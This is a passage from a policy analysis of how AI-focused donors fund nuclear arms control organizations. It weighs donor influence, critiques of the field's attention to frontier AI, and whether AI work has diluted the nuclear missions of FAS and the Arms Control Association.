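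About half of the $2.7 million in explicit AI grants paid for nuclear work, if a third of the budget of FAS's $1.5 million project is counted as nuclear. That project published papers on six subjects, two of them nuclear. The Carnegie Corporation's $900,000 is plainly for nuclear subjects, and the Bulletin's $315,975 is mostly for others. Including the five grants for new technology in general, all of which are about nuclear risk, would raise the nuclear share to about three-quarters.

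The donors have also continued to fund nuclear work unrelated to AI. In January 2026 the Carnegie Corporation gave US Pugwash $500,000 for scientists' research and diplomacy on nuclear dangers, and gave the Carnegie Endowment $500,000 for work on strategic stability and proliferation. The consortium gave VERTIC, the London verification charity, $473,500 to estimate the size of China's nuclear program from open sources. The Ploughshares Fund separately funds the Bulletin's coverage of nuclear weapons, according to the fund's *Our Grantees*.

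### Donor influence

The strongest research on donors' influence over nuclear policy groups is about money from the arms industry and governments, not from AI donors. In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, Egeland and Pelopidas looked at 45 leading foreign policy think tanks, all of which acknowledged money from companies that make nuclear weapons, from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, or from both. Their essay is based on a scholarly article, *No such thing as a free donation?*, which also draws on interviews.

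Egeland and Pelopidas found three ways in which money affects research. A few donors, or think tank directors acting for them, had suppressed work they disliked, and one analyst described an entire project being cancelled. More often, analysts censored themselves to avoid offending a funder, and most of those interviewed admitted doing so. But Egeland and Pelopidas thought the most important influence was the choice of what to fund. One analyst said, "If you can control which questions are asked, you also control the discourse."

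The AI grants show no sign of suppression, and there is some evidence against it. Ankit Panda wrote in a newsletter that FAS and the Future of Life Institute together asked him for his paper on the nuclear comparison. The paper questions that comparison, which advocates of AI controls often rely on. The Carnegie Corporation published Mian and Glaser's doubts about new technology in October 2025. Three months later it gave Princeton $800,000, the largest of its 20 grants that month. McKeon said it was "a good thing" that grantees disagreed.

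Self-censorship is harder to rule out, because it leaves no record. FAS and its funder worked together closely enough that it is reasonable to ask about it. In May 2026 they jointly presented the project's final report at a gala in Washington, along with awards for work on AI. FAS's announcement called the institute "the world's oldest and largest AI think tank" (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Some of Egeland and Pelopidas's interviewees said donors want this kind of public association with respected experts. Such association is common in philanthropy and does not mean the findings were wrong, but it makes it harder for outsiders to judge a grantee's independence.

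The obvious safeguard for the Bulletin would be a rule that the donor has no say in its articles. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* includes such a rule for another journalism project, on AI's threats to society, but the institute's short record of the Bulletin grant does not. The magazine may well have its own policy, and it has published skeptics of AI catastrophe, including Ian Stewart.

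AI donors clearly influence which subjects nuclear groups work on. According to its *2024 Grants*, the Future of Life Institute gave general support to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and to Encode, which lobbied for the 2024 provision on AI and nuclear weapons. In 2025 it also gave general support to the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, which the Carnegie Corporation had named as a partner in the Arms Control Association's project. Those groups can decide how to use the money, whereas FAS and the Bulletin received money for stated projects on AI. The institute has in effect trusted AI groups to set their own priorities while hiring nuclear groups to work on the institute's. Nuclear groups that lost general support when MacArthur left are in a weak position to turn such projects down.

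### The opposite complaint

Some critics think nuclear specialists have paid too little attention to AI, or have focused on the wrong part of it. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue that the laboratories building frontier AI are now powerful actors in world security and can change it faster than governments can write rules. On this view, a company's decision to release a model may affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction as much as many government decisions do. All three have long experience in nuclear policy, and the Arms Control Association published their article in its journal. Douglas Shaw also led NTI's 2025 study, which contained little about frontier AI.

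The grants give this complaint some support. Both of the Carnegie Corporation's explicit AI grants are for work on AI in nuclear systems. Only the Future of Life Institute, an AI donor, gave nuclear groups money to look at frontier AI or the companies behind it. Each donor pays for its own concern, so a nuclear organization without an AI donor has little money for work on frontier AI.

Many nuclear specialists were also slow to see why AI mattered. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* recalled that most people in nuclear policy had been unsure what AI would change or how it would be used. That uncertainty helps explain why official nuclear documents said so little about it.

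A related criticism is that the field worries about the wrong danger even when it looks at AI in nuclear systems. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and that experts should pay more attention to how AI makes people more likely to start a war, for example through arms races and miscalculation. This is a fair criticism of some campaigns for a launch ban but less fair to the research, since RAND, SIPRI and NTI had all studied how AI could frighten or mislead governments. The article also overstates AI's part in the Doomsday Clock's move to 85 seconds, which the Bulletin's board attributed mainly to other causes.

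Nuclear organizations cannot satisfy both sets of critics with the staff they have. Work on frontier AI would answer Shaw, Herzog and Potter, but it is further from nuclear weapons than anything the Arms Control Association is doing now, so it would strengthen the case of people who fear that the nuclear mission is being diluted. Nuclear groups are also less needed in frontier AI, because AI safety organizations have more money and attract far more applicants, though few of them know how a missile warning reaches a president. The exceptions are subjects such as verification or control of weapons materials, where frontier AI policy requires knowledge that nuclear specialists already have.

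### Measuring dilution

A researcher could tell whether AI work has weakened a nuclear organization by comparing how its staff spent their time, what it published, and how much unrestricted income it had before and after the work began.

The amount of nuclear work matters more than its share of the total. Suppose an organization has ten nuclear specialists and hires five people to work on AI. The nuclear share of its staff falls from 100% to 67%, but it has lost no nuclear work. If it instead moves two of the ten to AI, the nuclear share falls only to 80%, but it loses a fifth of its nuclear work. Publication counts also depend on how papers about both subjects, such as one on AI in early warning, are classified. Counting them as AI work makes dilution look larger than counting them as nuclear work does.

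The Arms Control Association is the easiest organization to test because it disclosed its budget and staff when MacArthur withdrew. The figures below compare its 2021 budget and staff with its AI work in 2025 and 2026.

| Measure | Before | AI work since | AI as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $1.6 million a year, including $400,000 in general support from MacArthur | At most $250,000 a year from the Carnegie Corporation | about 16% |
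| Staff | 11.5 full-time staff | Two named people who work partly on AI | at most 17% |
| Public work | No comparable count | Two of 12 press appearances in an August 2026 newsletter | 17% |

The income figure assumes that the association's $500,000 grant lasts 24 months, like FAS's grant from the same competition (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Federation of American Scientists*, 2025). The figure is a maximum because the association has partners on the project. The three shares are close partly by luck, since the numbers are small and the income and staff shares compare recent work with a 2021 baseline. Press appearances are also a rough substitute for publications.

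Still, the figures suggest that AI takes up no more than about a sixth of the association's work, and its main AI project is about nuclear weapons, so AI has done little to dilute its subject. The kind of funding it receives has changed more. The AI grant is worth at most five-eighths of what MacArthur gave each year, and it is tied to one project, whereas MacArthur's money was general support. MacArthur announced its departure more than four years before the AI grant, so AI did not cause the loss of that support.

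AI money is more likely to have diluted the nuclear mission at FAS, because four of the six subjects in its AI project were not nuclear. That project brought in about four times as much a year as the Carnegie Corporation's grant for research on mobile launchers, which Carnegie calls "one-time funding." FAS's other income isn't weighted toward nuclear work either. Packard Foundation's *Federation of American Scientists* lists four grants worth $580,000 in 2025 and 2026, none of them for nuclear weapons, on subjects such as tracking changes in federal data.

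But FAS was already a general science policy organization before it took the AI money, and its nuclear specialists have kept publishing their counts of the world's arsenals. They spent some of their time on AI, as when Matt Korda helped with the report on data centers. The grant records do not show how much time they spent, or how much unrestricted money FAS had before and after. The AI project ended in May 2026, while the launcher grant runs until September 2027. If FAS now pays for more AI work out of general funds, that work will compete with its nuclear program for money.
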